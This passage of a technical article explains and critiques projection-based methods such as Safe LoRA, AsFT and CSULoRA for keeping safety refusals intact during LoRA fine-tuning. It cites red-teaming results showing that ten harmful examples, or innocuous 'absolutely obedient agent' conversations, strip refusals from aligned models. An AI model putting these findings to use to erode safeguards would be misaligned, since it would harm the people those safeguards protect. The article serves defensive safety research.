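# Subspace and null-space projection to preserve safety during capability fine-tuning

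## Why does fine-tuning weaken safety training, and how could a projection prevent it?

Subspace and null-space projection methods are techniques for training a language model on a new task without weakening its refusal of harmful requests. Any change to a model's weights can be split into a part that lies along a chosen set of directions and a part at right angles to them. If the chosen directions are related to safety, a trainer can keep one part and discard the other. Researchers have applied this idea to safety mostly since 2024, using mathematics from older work on networks that learn several tasks in a row.

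A language model gets its general abilities by learning to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then align it by training it further on instructions paired with good answers, and often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer the training. Part of this training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for malware or help with fraud. A safety-aligned model is one that has learned to refuse such requests.

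Many users want to adapt the aligned model to a downstream task such as mathematics, code or summarisation. Capability fine-tuning does this by training the model further on prompts paired with the desired answers, which adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. The training objective does not account for refusals. Fine-tuning changes each weight matrix W to W + ΔW, where ΔW is the update.

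*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a way to fine-tune a model with far fewer trainable numbers, and most projection methods build on it. LoRA freezes W and writes the update as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. If W is d by k, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, this cuts the trainable numbers from about 16.8 million to 65,536. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. After training, BA can be added into W so that the finished model runs no slower. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the file that stores one fine-tuned version from 350 GB to 35 MB. A rank-8 update can also change a layer's output along at most eight directions, which makes it convenient to inspect and project.

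### How little it takes to weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful). Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo for five passes over 10 harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the share of its responses rated 5 from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with 10 examples and to 80.0% with 100.

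Screening the training data for harmful text does not solve the problem. Qi and colleagues also wrote 10 innocuous conversations in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent". None of the moderation tools they tried flagged these conversations. But after GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on them for ten passes and tested under the same identity, its answers to 87.3% of the harmful instructions received the worst harmfulness rating.

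The same study found that fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the user has no bad intent. One pass over Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly, a similar collection, led to somewhat lower rates of 23.9% and 12.1%. High learning rates and small batches made the safety loss worse.

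Both of those models are now outdated, but newer models show the same effect. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples. The share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4%; for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. The 75.4% figure reflects fairly rough fine-tuning, since Llama's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% in the same run. With LoRA, the unsafe share was only 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000. Both models are much smaller than current frontier systems, and the study does not establish whether those are equally fragile.

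Researchers are less sure why fine-tuning weakens safety training than that it does. Qi and colleagues suggested that the cause could be catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones, or a tension between being helpful and being harmless. Others blame gradient conflict. The gradient is the direction in weight space along which the loss changes fastest, and some training examples may happen to have gradients that work against the safety training. Guo, Chen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict according to one published ranking. Unsafe answers still rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Conflict therefore seems to worsen the damage but isn't necessary for it.

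Their explanation is that the fine-tuned model still represents a request as harmful, but its last layers no longer turn that into a refusal. Ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to 0%. If they are right, a method that only removes conflict may leave much of the harm in place. However, a projection tries to remove the conflicting part of every update, and choosing low-conflict examples is cruder than that.

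Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data helps, but Qi and colleagues found that it does not fully restore the original model's safety. After fine-tuning on Alpaca with 1,000 safety examples added, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the worst-rated kind of answer 22.1% of the time, compared with 5.5% before fine-tuning. This gap is one reason to constrain the fine-tuning update itself.

### What the measures count

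Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that the model either doesn't refuse or answers harmfully, depending on the paper. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) counts an attack as successful if the response contains no phrase from a list of refusal keywords. Guo, Chen and colleagues use another language model to judge whether the response is unsafe. If a damaged model answers a request for bomb-making instructions with gibberish, the first test counts a successful attack and the second does not. Comparing ASRs from different papers therefore means little unless they use the same test.

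The harmfulness score is the average of the 1 to 5 ratings. An average of 3 could come from middling answers to every request, or from perfect refusals to half the requests and full compliance with the rest. Qi and colleagues also report a harmfulness rate, which is the share of responses rated 5. Their percentages above are harmfulness rates. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the similar term "harmful score" for a percentage that works like an ASR.

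Every safety score should be reported with a task score, because a method that blocked all learning would preserve safety perfectly. The task score is usually accuracy on held-out questions for mathematics or classification, and word overlap with a reference summary for summarisation.

### Projection from scratch

A weight update is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a vector in a space with one dimension per number. The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. When it is zero, the vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding a few chosen vectors. In three-dimensional space, for example, a line or plane through the origin is a subspace. Orthogonal projection onto a subspace keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace and removes the part orthogonal to it.

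Two dimensions are enough to show it. Let the protected direction be v = (3, 4) and the proposed update u = (2, 1). The part of u that lies along v is

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\,v = \frac{2\times3 + 1\times4}{3\times3 + 4\times4}\,(3,4) = \frac{10}{25}\,(3,4) = (1.2,\ 1.6).$$

Subtracting it from u leaves (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with v is 0.8 × 3 + (−0.6) × 4 = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the remaining update does not move along v. The squared length has fallen from 5 to 1 because u pointed mostly in the protected direction. An update that was already orthogonal to v would not have changed.

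The same numbers can illustrate the null space. A layer of the network multiplies its input x by W, so an update changes the output by ΔW·x. Suppose a layer has a single row of weights and a harmful prompt produces the input (3, 4) there. The raw update (2, 1) shifts the output on that prompt by 10, while the projected update (0.8, −0.6) shifts it by 0. On the input (4, −3), which is orthogonal to (3, 4), both updates shift the output by 5, so the layer can still learn there. The null space of the harmful prompts consists of the input directions orthogonal to all the inputs they produce at the layer, and an update confined to it leaves the layer's output on those prompts unchanged. A new task's inputs will rarely be fully orthogonal to those of the harmful prompts. On the input (5, 0), for example, projection reduces the shift from 10 to 4, removing more than half of the change that fine-tuning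 would have made.

Real data are messier, which is why some methods use singular value decomposition (SVD). Suppose a second harmful prompt produces the input (3.1, 3.9), nearly the same as the first. Strictly speaking, the two inputs now span the whole plane and leave no null space. SVD factorises a matrix into directions at right angles to each other and ranks them by how much of the matrix each accounts for. For these two inputs, the first direction accounts for 99.98% of the total squared length and the second for the remaining 0.02%. A practitioner sets a cut-off, treats the second direction as noise, and allows fine-tuning to change the weights along it. Every method that uses SVD has to choose a cut-off, so it keeps the outputs for these inputs nearly, but not exactly, unchanged.

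### Where the idea came from

Continual learning is the study of networks that learn tasks one after another. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, allowed weights to change only in directions orthogonal to all the inputs on which the network had already trained, a method they called orthogonal weight modification. They put the old inputs into the columns of a matrix A and multiplied each new gradient by

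$$P = I - A(A^{T}A + \alpha I)^{-1}A^{T},$$

where I is the identity matrix and α is a small constant that guards against noise. (Their paper prints the formula without the last transpose, which leaves the matrix sizes mismatched; *Generative Feature Replay with Orthogonal Weight Modification for Continual Learning* (2020) gives it in full.) With A = (3, 4) as a single column and α close to zero, P turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6), as before. The method worked strikingly well on a classifier that sat on top of a fixed image-recognition network and learned the 1,000 categories of ImageNet in sequence. It reached 75.2% accuracy, against 4.3% for ordinary sequential training and 78.3% for learning all the categories together.

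Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, instead stored the gradients of the network's outputs on old examples and removed any component along them from each new gradient. They didn't use loss gradients because these shrink towards zero on examples the network already handles well, and so carry little information about them. They also proved that the projected step still helps the new task. In the worked example, if the new task's gradient is (2, 1), its dot product with the projected gradient (0.8, −0.6) is 1. Because this is positive, the loss still falls, though at a fifth of the original rate for the same step size. The stored gradients describe the network as it was when the old task ended, so they become less accurate as the weights change, and large learning rates did degrade the results. On a sequence of five digit-recognition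 tasks, accuracy on the first ended at 79.5%, compared with 60.6% for plain training and 93.2% for learning all five together.

The two approaches are closely related. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) point out in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* that the gradient for a layer is the error signal multiplied by the layer's input, so every gradient step is a combination of inputs. After each task, they ran SVD once on a sample of the task's activations (the inputs that reach each layer), kept the fewest directions that accounted for a set share of the total, and projected later gradients away from those directions. Storing directions took far less memory than storing gradients, and the old data didn't have to be kept.

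Model editing, which changes single facts in a model while trying to preserve the others, then brought the idea to language models. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) treats a layer as a store in which an input, the key, retrieves a fact. It estimates K₀, the matrix of keys for the facts to protect, from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Because a matrix with that many columns is awkward to decompose, it uses the much smaller matrix K₀K₀ᵀ, which has the same null space. It keeps the directions whose eigenvalues (the squares of the singular values of K₀) are at most 0.01 and projects each edit onto them. The two nearly identical inputs above give a second eigenvalue of about 0.0098, so this rule would narrowly count that direction as free.

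In exact arithmetic, an edit of this kind has no effect on the protected keys. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3 8B, 98.9% of AlphaEdit's edits succeeded on one benchmark, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, the standard method it modifies. But specificity, which tests whether neighbouring facts stay the same, still fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit, and to 51.6% with MEMIT. The proof covers only the keys used in the estimate, up to the cut-off, and much of what a model knows evidently lies outside them.

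Safety makes that limitation more serious. When the goal is to preserve an old task or a fact, the trainer knows which inputs matter, because the task comes with a dataset and the fact comes with a key. But a model should refuse even harmful requests that nobody has written yet, so any list of harmful prompts is only a sample. People who fine-tune a published model usually lack the developers' safety-training data, so they must estimate the safety directions from a substitute, such as public harmful prompts or the difference between two released sets of weights. A fine-tuning set can also contain harmful examples that someone put there on purpose, whereas in continual learning the new task is not designed to destroy the old one. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) extend orthogonal gradient descent to safety in *SafeAnchor*, and note that methods which keep tasks from interfering with one another have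 no mechanism for protecting a behavioural property.

### Keep updates inside, or keep them out?

Methods differ in how they use the safety directions. In Safe LoRA, Hsu and colleagues subtract the unaligned base model's weights from the aligned model's, layer by layer, to get an alignment direction. They hypothesise that updates which deviate from this direction are the root cause of lost safety. Safe LoRA therefore projects the update onto the alignment subspace, dropping the orthogonal part, in the layers where the update deviates most from that subspace. AsFT, a later method, penalises updates along harmful directions instead of using a projection.

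Guo, Wu and Yiu instead estimate a subspace that matters for safe responses and remove the task gradient's component in that subspace. GuardSpace, by Zhang and colleagues, similarly confines updates to the null space of harmful prompts. In the two-dimensional example, the earlier approach would keep (1.2, 1.6), while these methods would keep (0.8, −0.6). If both approaches used the same direction, each would discard the component that the other keeps.

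The two approaches define the safety direction somewhat differently, which probably explains why both have been reported to work. The difference between a model's weights before and after alignment contains everything that alignment changed, including how the model holds a conversation. Gradients on safe responses, or activations on harmful prompts, identify something narrower. In experiments by Guo, Wu and Yiu, Safe LoRA and SafeAnchor both left the model safer than plain LoRA did, SafeAnchor by more. But SafeAnchor also adds a penalty term and a repair step, so we can't tell from this comparison which way to project.

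Both approaches have a weakness in principle. Keeping updates inside the alignment direction protects safety only if fine-tuning does not push backwards along it, because a subspace includes both senses of every direction in it. For example, the update (−3, −4) lies on the line through the origin and (3, 4), so projecting onto that line leaves it unchanged. In weight space, such an update would move the model directly back towards its unaligned base. Keeping updates out of the protected directions avoids this problem, but it depends on a complete estimate of those directions, and it removes any task progress that lay along them.

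### When to project

Projecting the update after training takes the least computation. Safe LoRA uses a finished adapter and two sets of published weights, and needs no data or further training. But the optimiser produced the update as a whole, and once training has ended it cannot adjust the rest to compensate for the part that the projection removes.

Projecting at each training step gives it that chance, since every new gradient comes from weights that already respect the constraint. In SafeAnchor, this makes each step take about 18% longer. Adam, the usual optimiser, can undo the projection because it rescales each entry of the gradient separately. Its first step keeps little more than the signs, so it would turn the safe direction (0.8, −0.6) into roughly (1, −1), whose dot product with (3, 4) is −1 instead of 0. It therefore matters whether the projection comes before or after the rescaling.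 SafeAnchor's pseudocode shows a plain gradient step, but the experiments used a variant of Adam.

The remaining option is to choose the initial values of the trainable matrices. GuardSpace builds its starting A and B from the components of W that matter least on harmful prompts and freezes the rest. Initialisation alone does not limit later updates, so GuardSpace also builds a projector P into the layer, making the trainable part BAP. This product is zero, up to the cut-off, on the inputs used to estimate P, whatever values A and B take, so an optimiser cannot undo the constraint by rescaling updates.

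## Does keeping updates along the alignment direction keep a model safe?

In Safe LoRA, Hsu and colleagues correct a finished adapter one weight matrix at a time. For each matrix, the alignment direction is

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}.$$

For Llama-2, the aligned model is the chat version and the unaligned model is the base version that Meta released with it. They then build a projector from V:

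$$\hat{C} = V(V^{T}V)^{-1}V^{T}.$$

This is the standard formula for orthogonal projection onto the column space of V, the set of all outputs V can produce. ĈΔW is therefore the part of the update whose outputs lie in that set.

Computing Ĉ took 2.17 seconds per layer on an Nvidia H100 processor. Hsu and colleagues therefore also propose a faster version, which took 0.0086 seconds:

$$C = \frac{VV^{T}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}.$$

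The Frobenius norm ‖V‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of V. The PureBad results below come from this faster version.

Projecting every layer could remove much of what the adapter has learned, so Safe LoRA tests each layer first. It computes the cosine of the angle between the update and its projected copy,

$$\cos = \frac{\langle \Delta W,\ C\Delta W\rangle_F}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F\,\lVert C\Delta W\rVert_F},$$

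where the angle brackets stand for the dot product of two matrices treated as long lists of numbers. A cosine of 1 means that the projection did not turn the update at all. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, CΔW replaces ΔW. Otherwise the layer keeps its original update. A trainer can also fix the number of layers in advance and project those with the lowest cosines.

### Results on harmful and harmless data

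Hsu and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices in each attention layer. One of their datasets, PureBad, consists of 100 harmful examples, and for it they projected every layer. They also used about 50,000 examples from Alpaca. They measured general usefulness with MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates a model's answers to conversation questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Model and data | Version | ASR | Harmfulness score (1–5) | MT-Bench |
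|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, PureBad | Before fine-tuning | 3.03% | 1.058 | 6.31 |
| | LoRA | 95.76% | 4.66 | 4.54 |
| | Safe LoRA | 3.03% | 1.055 | 6.34 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PureBad | Before fine-tuning | 7.27% | 1.097 | 5.18 |
| | LoRA | 94.85% | 4.637 | 5.85 |
| | Safe LoRA | 6.36% | 1.10 | 5.05 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | LoRA | 86.67% | 2.25 | 5.06 |
| | Safe LoRA | 6.67% | 1.09 | 5.62 |

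On Llama-2, Safe LoRA fully restored the safety lost in fine-tuning. On Llama-3, it restored refusals but had the lowest MT-Bench score of the methods compared. SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the training data, did better on both measures, with an attack success rate of 3.64% and an MT-Bench score of 5.82.

The gap between the models also appeared when Hsu and colleagues added the 100 harmful examples to 1,000 dialogues for summarisation. Projecting 7 matrices cut Llama-2's ASR from 45.45% to 8.79%. Llama-3 needed projection in about 35% of its layers, and its ASR fell only from 20.61% to 10.30%. Google's Gemma's ASR fell from 93.33% to 32.42%, which is still high. Hsu and colleagues think Llama-3's alignment matrix is less effective because the model's alignment is weaker to begin with.

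On Alpaca, the ASR is 86.67% but the average harmfulness score is only 2.25, so many of the responses that lacked a refusal phrase can't have been very harmful. The paper also reports inconsistent results for Safe LoRA on this dataset. The fast version's MT-Bench score is 6.35 in the comparison of the two projectors but 5.62 elsewhere, a larger gap than the differences between the defences. The paper gives no Alpaca result for Llama-3 because fine-tuning at a sensible learning rate raised its ASR by only about 3 points.

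### What the two formulas do to an update

A short derivation, which does not come from the paper, shows that the exact formula has a problem. If V is square and invertible, then (VᵀV)⁻¹ equals V⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹, and so

$$\hat{C} = V\,V^{-1}(V^{T})^{-1}V^{T} = I.$$

The column space of an invertible matrix is the whole space, so no update can lie outside it. The projector is therefore the identity matrix, and multiplying by it changes nothing. Every layer's update would have a cosine of 1 with its projection, and Safe LoRA would return the harmful adapter unchanged.

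This case matters because the query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B are square, 4,096 by 4,096. If a square V is not invertible, VᵀV has no inverse and the formula is undefined. A pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only along the directions where it isn't zero, would then give a genuine projector, as would an SVD that drops the smallest singular values.

On PureBad, however, the exact version gave Llama-2 a harmfulness score of 1.18 and an MT-Bench score of 5.96, compared with 4.66 and 4.54 for the unprojected adapter. The matrix that Hsu and colleagues computed therefore cannot have been the identity. Perhaps V lacked full rank and they used a pseudo-inverse, or perhaps rounding errors affected the result. Forming VᵀV squares the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of V, so a ratio of 10,000 becomes 100 million, which is more than 32-bit arithmetic can resolve. The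 computed inverse would then be partly noise. Determining which explanation is right would require the singular values of V and the code that inverted the matrix.

The formula also doesn't match the reasoning behind it. Hsu and colleagues describe V as a safety-related vector in the space of all possible weight matrices. Projecting an update onto that single vector would leave only a multiple of V, which would be tiny for almost any update. Their formula instead keeps every update whose columns lie in the column space of V. This is a much larger set, and it includes every possible update if V is invertible.

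The fast version is not a projector at all. A projector either keeps a direction or deletes it, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. C instead multiplies each direction by its own factor, σ²/‖V‖_F, where σ is the singular value of V for that direction. Take

$$V = \begin{pmatrix}0.3 & 0\\ 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lVert V\rVert_F = \sqrt{0.09+0.01}\approx 0.316,\qquad C \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.285 & 0\\ 0 & 0.032\end{pmatrix}.$$

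Here the exact projector is the identity. If the update ΔW is also the identity matrix, the exact version leaves it unchanged, while the fast version reduces its length from 1.41 to 0.29, a loss of about 80%. The cosine between the update and its projected copy is still about 0.78, because cosine ignores length. If every entry of V were ten times smaller, the cosine would be the same, but the projected update would have 2% of its original length.

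Updates to real layers probably shrink much more than this. The squared singular values of V add up to ‖V‖_F², so the factors σ²/‖V‖_F add up to ‖V‖_F. For an n by n matrix, their average is ‖V‖_F/n, which is the root-mean-square size of the entries of V. If alignment changed a typical weight by 0.001, C multiplies the update by 0.001 on average across directions. The update will shrink less in the directions where alignment changed the weights most, and could grow in some of them. But unless V is concentrated in very few directions, a layer that fails the cosine test will lose nearly all of its update.

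The cosine also means something different in the two versions. With an orthogonal projector, it equals the fraction of the update's length that the projection keeps, so a low value shows that most of the update lies outside the subspace. With the fast version, it measures how unevenly C stretches the update.

### Direction or size?

The algebra suggests that Safe LoRA works for a simpler reason. It shrinks the updates of the layers it projects, which moves the model back towards its original weights, and the original model was safe.

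The PureBad results fit this account well. After Hsu and colleagues projected every layer, Llama-2 matched its original scores on all three measures. Llama-3's MT-Bench score ended at 5.05, close to its original 5.18 and well below the 5.85 it reached with plain LoRA. Applying the same correction after fine-tuning all of Llama-2's weights on PureBad again gave an ASR of 3.03% and an MT-Bench score of 6.40. Recovering the original model is the ideal outcome for a dataset that teaches nothing useful, but deleting the adapter would also recover it.

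Their reason for projecting every layer has the same weakness. The distance between the update and its projected copy was much greater for PureBad than for Alpaca, and they took this as a sign that training had moved the model in an unsafe direction. But if C shrinks almost everything, that distance is roughly the length of the update, so a large distance may only mean that training moved the weights further.

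In *Safe Pruning LoRA*, Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on dialogue summaries mixed with the PureBad examples, and flagged the ten layers whose updates lay furthest from their projected copies. They then either replaced the flagged updates with the projected copies or deleted them. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, projection cut the ASR from 25.32% to 6.73% and deletion cut it to 6.92%. The ASR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 9.07% with projection and 8.85% with deletion, and on Gemma-7B it was 29.65% with projection and 25.64% with deletion. The summaries were about equally good either way. Projection had slightly better harmfulness scores on three of the four models, but these scores may not be reliable, because Ao and colleagues report a score of 0.79 for another experiment on a scale that starts at 1.

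So the part of the update that projection kept seems to have made little difference in those layers. A more direct test would be to shrink each flagged update to the length it has after projection, without changing its direction, and check whether refusals return to the same extent. Projecting onto random subspaces of the same dimension would be another useful control.

Even if the repair is mostly shrinkage, the cosine test could still be good at picking which layers to repair. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) uses the test only for this selection. When a layer fails, the method blends its update with that of a second adapter trained to give safe answers to harmful prompts. The paper compares selection by cosine with selection by Euclidean distance on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With cosine selection, the model solved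 78.5% of the problems and gave harmful answers to 8.8% of the test prompts, compared with 42.1% and 17.4% with Euclidean distance.

Ao and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion: in their tests, ranking layers by a normalised distance worked better than ranking them by the cosine. Their normalisation subtracts the same average from every layer's distance and multiplies by the same constant, so it puts the layers in the same order as plain Euclidean distance. The two studies use different data and treat the flagged layers differently, which may explain the conflict. Still, researchers currently don't agree on how to tell from an adapter's weights which layers have become unsafe.

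### The narrow safety basin

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, object to Safe LoRA on different grounds. Projecting some layers and not others after training can disrupt features that the layers learned together. They prefer to discourage unwanted updates during training, by adding a penalty to the task loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert (I - C)\,\Delta W\rVert^{2}.$$

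C is the exact projector here, so (I − C)ΔW is the part of the update that lies outside the alignment subspace. The constant λ sets how strongly training penalizes this part. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned to classify news articles, with 10% harmful examples in the data, the penalty reduced the share of harmful answers from 17.6% to 4.0% without loss of accuracy.

The case for keeping updates along the alignment direction rests on measurements of how far a model's weights can move before it becomes unsafe. Yang and colleagues shifted the weights of safety-aligned models by increasing amounts along different directions. Llama-2 stayed safe up to a shift of 0.129 along the alignment direction, but only up to 0.0099 along a direction obtained by fine-tuning on harmful data. The gap was wider for Qwen-2 (0.659 versus 0.0149) and Gemma-2 (0.307 versus 0.0046). The researchers call this shape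 a narrow safety basin, which is long in the alignment direction and has steep sides.

The measurements support an asymmetry between those two directions. But the harmful direction comes from training the model to comply with harmful requests, so it is bound to be dangerous, and we can infer little from it about the many other directions orthogonal to the alignment direction. Earlier work that Yang and colleagues build on found that models stay safe under moderate shifts in random directions, which are also almost orthogonal to the alignment direction. If leaving the corridor were dangerous in general, those shifts should also have made the model unsafe.

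The tolerance measure is also limited because it is defined as the largest safe shift either way along a direction. A high value along the alignment direction could therefore come entirely from moving further towards alignment, and would not show that moving back towards the base model is safe.

### Are harmful updates unusually orthogonal?

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on between 10 and 500 harmful examples and measured the cosine between the resulting updates and the alignment direction. The cosine averaged 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ for these updates and more than ten times that, 8.5 × 10⁻³, for random directions. They concluded that harmful updates are far closer to orthogonal to the alignment direction than would be expected by chance.

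The cosine between two independent random directions in N dimensions averages zero and typically has a magnitude of about 1/√N, so two such directions are almost always nearly orthogonal when N is large.

| Weights compared | N | Typical cosine by chance |
|---|---|---|
| One 4,096 by 4,096 matrix | 16.8 million | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All 64 query and value matrices | 1.07 billion | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The whole model | about 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

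In every row, the cosine between the harmful update and the alignment direction is 2.6 to about 50 times the value expected by chance. If anything, the harmful updates were slightly less orthogonal to the alignment direction than independent random directions would be.

The result for random directions is odd. A typical cosine of 8.5 × 10⁻³ would fit a space of about 13,900 dimensions, fewer than the entries in four rows of a single weight matrix. The value also stayed between 8.481 × 10⁻³ and 8.491 × 10⁻³ in all six comparisons, whereas independent draws should scatter around zero and change sign. If each figure were the average size of many cosines, it would vary less, but it would still imply only about 8,800 dimensions. The random directions were probably not independent of the alignment direction, or the calculation used something other than the full weights.

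A comparison with harmless fine-tuning would be more informative than either figure. If fine-tuning a model to classify news also moves the weights at right angles to the alignment direction, orthogonality can't be used to tell harmful updates from useful ones. Yang and colleagues derived directions from benign data, but their table of cosines covers only the harmful and random directions.

### When the penalty is just weight decay

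Weight decay, a standard technique, penalises large weights. The relevant version here penalises the size of the update, λ‖ΔW‖², which pulls the model back towards its aligned starting point. C alone determines how much AsFT differs from this penalty.

If V is square and invertible, C is the identity, the penalty is zero, and AsFT becomes ordinary fine-tuning. V can't have been square and invertible in the experiments, because harmful answers declined as λ increased. At the other extreme, if C keeps very little of the update, I − C is close to the identity and the penalty is almost the same as weight decay. For example, if C keeps 400 of 4,096 output directions and the update is spread evenly across all 4,096, the penalty exempts less than 10% of the update's squared length. AsFT differs substantially from weight decay only if C keeps a large set of directions, or if training on the task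 pushes the update into the directions C keeps.

Weight decay would also produce several of the results. Raising λ from 0 to 10 made the model safer with little change in accuracy, and raising it further lowered accuracy. AsFT also stayed safe over a wider range of learning rates than methods that add safety data, as one would expect from any penalty that limits how far the weights move.

Yang and colleagues ran one control to test whether direction matters. They penalised the part of the update inside the alignment subspace instead of the part outside it, and the share of harmful answers stayed high at every value of λ, so the two penalties are not interchangeable. But if only a small part of the update lies inside the subspace, penalising that part barely restrains the update, which would be enough to explain the failure. Weight decay of equal strength would have been a better comparison.

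A variant of AsFT for models without a published base version gives better evidence that direction matters. It estimates harmful directions from harmful data and steers training into the space orthogonal to them. Across five training set sizes, it reduced the average share of harmful answers from 14.8% to 9.0%, with no loss of accuracy. If the estimate covers only a few directions, plain shrinkage is unlikely to explain the improvement. But standard AsFT reduced the share to 3.2% in the same setting, so the variant provides only about half of the benefit.

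### Weakening components instead of deleting them

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these difficulties. It also starts from V, but uses SVD to keep only enough leading directions to account for 95% of V's squared length. This gives a genuine projector even when V is invertible. It projects on both sides of the update because a weight matrix has both input and output directions, and alignment may have changed only some of each.

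The two projectors split an update into four blocks. One lies in the aligned subspace on both sides, two lie in it on one side only, and one lies outside it on both. CSULoRA keeps the fully aligned block exactly as it is and multiplies each of the others by

$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1+\lambda_b},\qquad \lambda_b = \frac{E_b}{E_{\text{aligned}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}}},$$

where E stands for squared length. This is the exact solution to the problem of staying close to the original update while paying a penalty for the other three blocks. The penalties come from the update itself, so there is no threshold to tune. A final SVD brings the result back to the adapter's original rank.

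How much CSULoRA shrinks an update depends on how the adapter's squared length is divided among the blocks. If the fully aligned block holds 40% and each of the other three holds 20%, then λ is 20/45 for those three, their multiplier γ is about 0.69, and the corrected update keeps 83% of its length. If instead the fully aligned block holds 2%, the two mixed blocks 8% and 10%, and the block outside the subspace 80%, the multipliers for the last three are 0.47, 0.41 and 0.08 respectively, and the update keeps only 24% of its length. No multiplier can fall below 0.048, so CSULoRA never deletes a block completely, but an adapter that lies mostly outside the aligned subspace still shrinks a lot.

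Marchenko Breneur and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. They measured task performance with IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit constraints such as a word limit. They counted an attack as successful if the response matched no refusal pattern.

| Model | Version | IFEval | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Before fine-tuning | 73.57% | 2.69% |
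| | LoRA | 82.96% | 60.58% |
| | Safe LoRA | 80.89% | 62.12% |
| | CSULoRA | 79.20% | 1.73% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | Before fine-tuning | 76.50% | 2.50% |
| | LoRA | 84.42% | 48.85% |
| | Safe LoRA | 85.06% | 4.04% |
| | CSULoRA | 85.78% | 1.35% |

CSULoRA left both models slightly safer than they were before fine-tuning. It did not reduce Gemma's task performance, but Llama kept 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning.

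Safe LoRA worked on Gemma but not at all on Llama. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues ran it with τ = 0.5, the default in the released code. They also tried 0.35, the value that Hsu and colleagues used for Llama-2, but it projected hardly any layers. A threshold that suits one model evidently doesn't carry over to another, which is unsurprising if the cosine depends on the spread of V's singular values, since that spread differs between models. Deleting ten layers, as Ao and colleagues recommend, also failed here, leaving ASRs of 52.31% and 50.19%.

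These results are the best in this group of methods, but they come from only two models and one random seed. The comparison also doesn't include an adapter scaled down uniformly to the same length. Uniform scaling alone might have weakened what the model learned from the unsafe examples before it weakened the main task, because those examples made up only 5% of the training data.

### Which two models define the direction?

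All of these methods depend on the choice of an aligned and an unaligned model. Hsu and colleagues tried two unaligned models for Llama-2, the published base version and a chat version whose safety they had destroyed by fine-tuning on harmful examples. Harmfulness scores were nearly the same with either, so they chose the base version, which anyone can download.

Djuhera and colleagues looked at the same question for Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, where Safe LoRA works poorly. In models fine-tuned on GSM8K, Safe LoRA reduced harmful answers only from 25.3% to 22.3% for Qwen-2, compared with 27.8% to 10.2% for Llama-2. They built the alignment subspace twice, once with the base model and once with a version of Qwen-2 that they had tuned on 500 safety examples. Most of the projections were the same for both subspaces. The main difference was in the scale of the cosines, which a trainer can offset by choosing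 a different τ.

They add that an off-the-shelf instruct model "is not sufficient", which is hard to interpret because their default pair contains one. Elsewhere they make a clearer, related point that instruct models are not all equally safe. This matters because a direction towards a less safe model can provide less safety. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 11.3% of their test prompts and Llama-2-7B-Chat to 5.0%.

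The agreement between different pairs may be evidence that V captures something real about alignment, but the results would also barely depend on the pair if a projected layer loses most of its update whichever models define V.

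## Can a model learn a task without changing how it processes harmful prompts?

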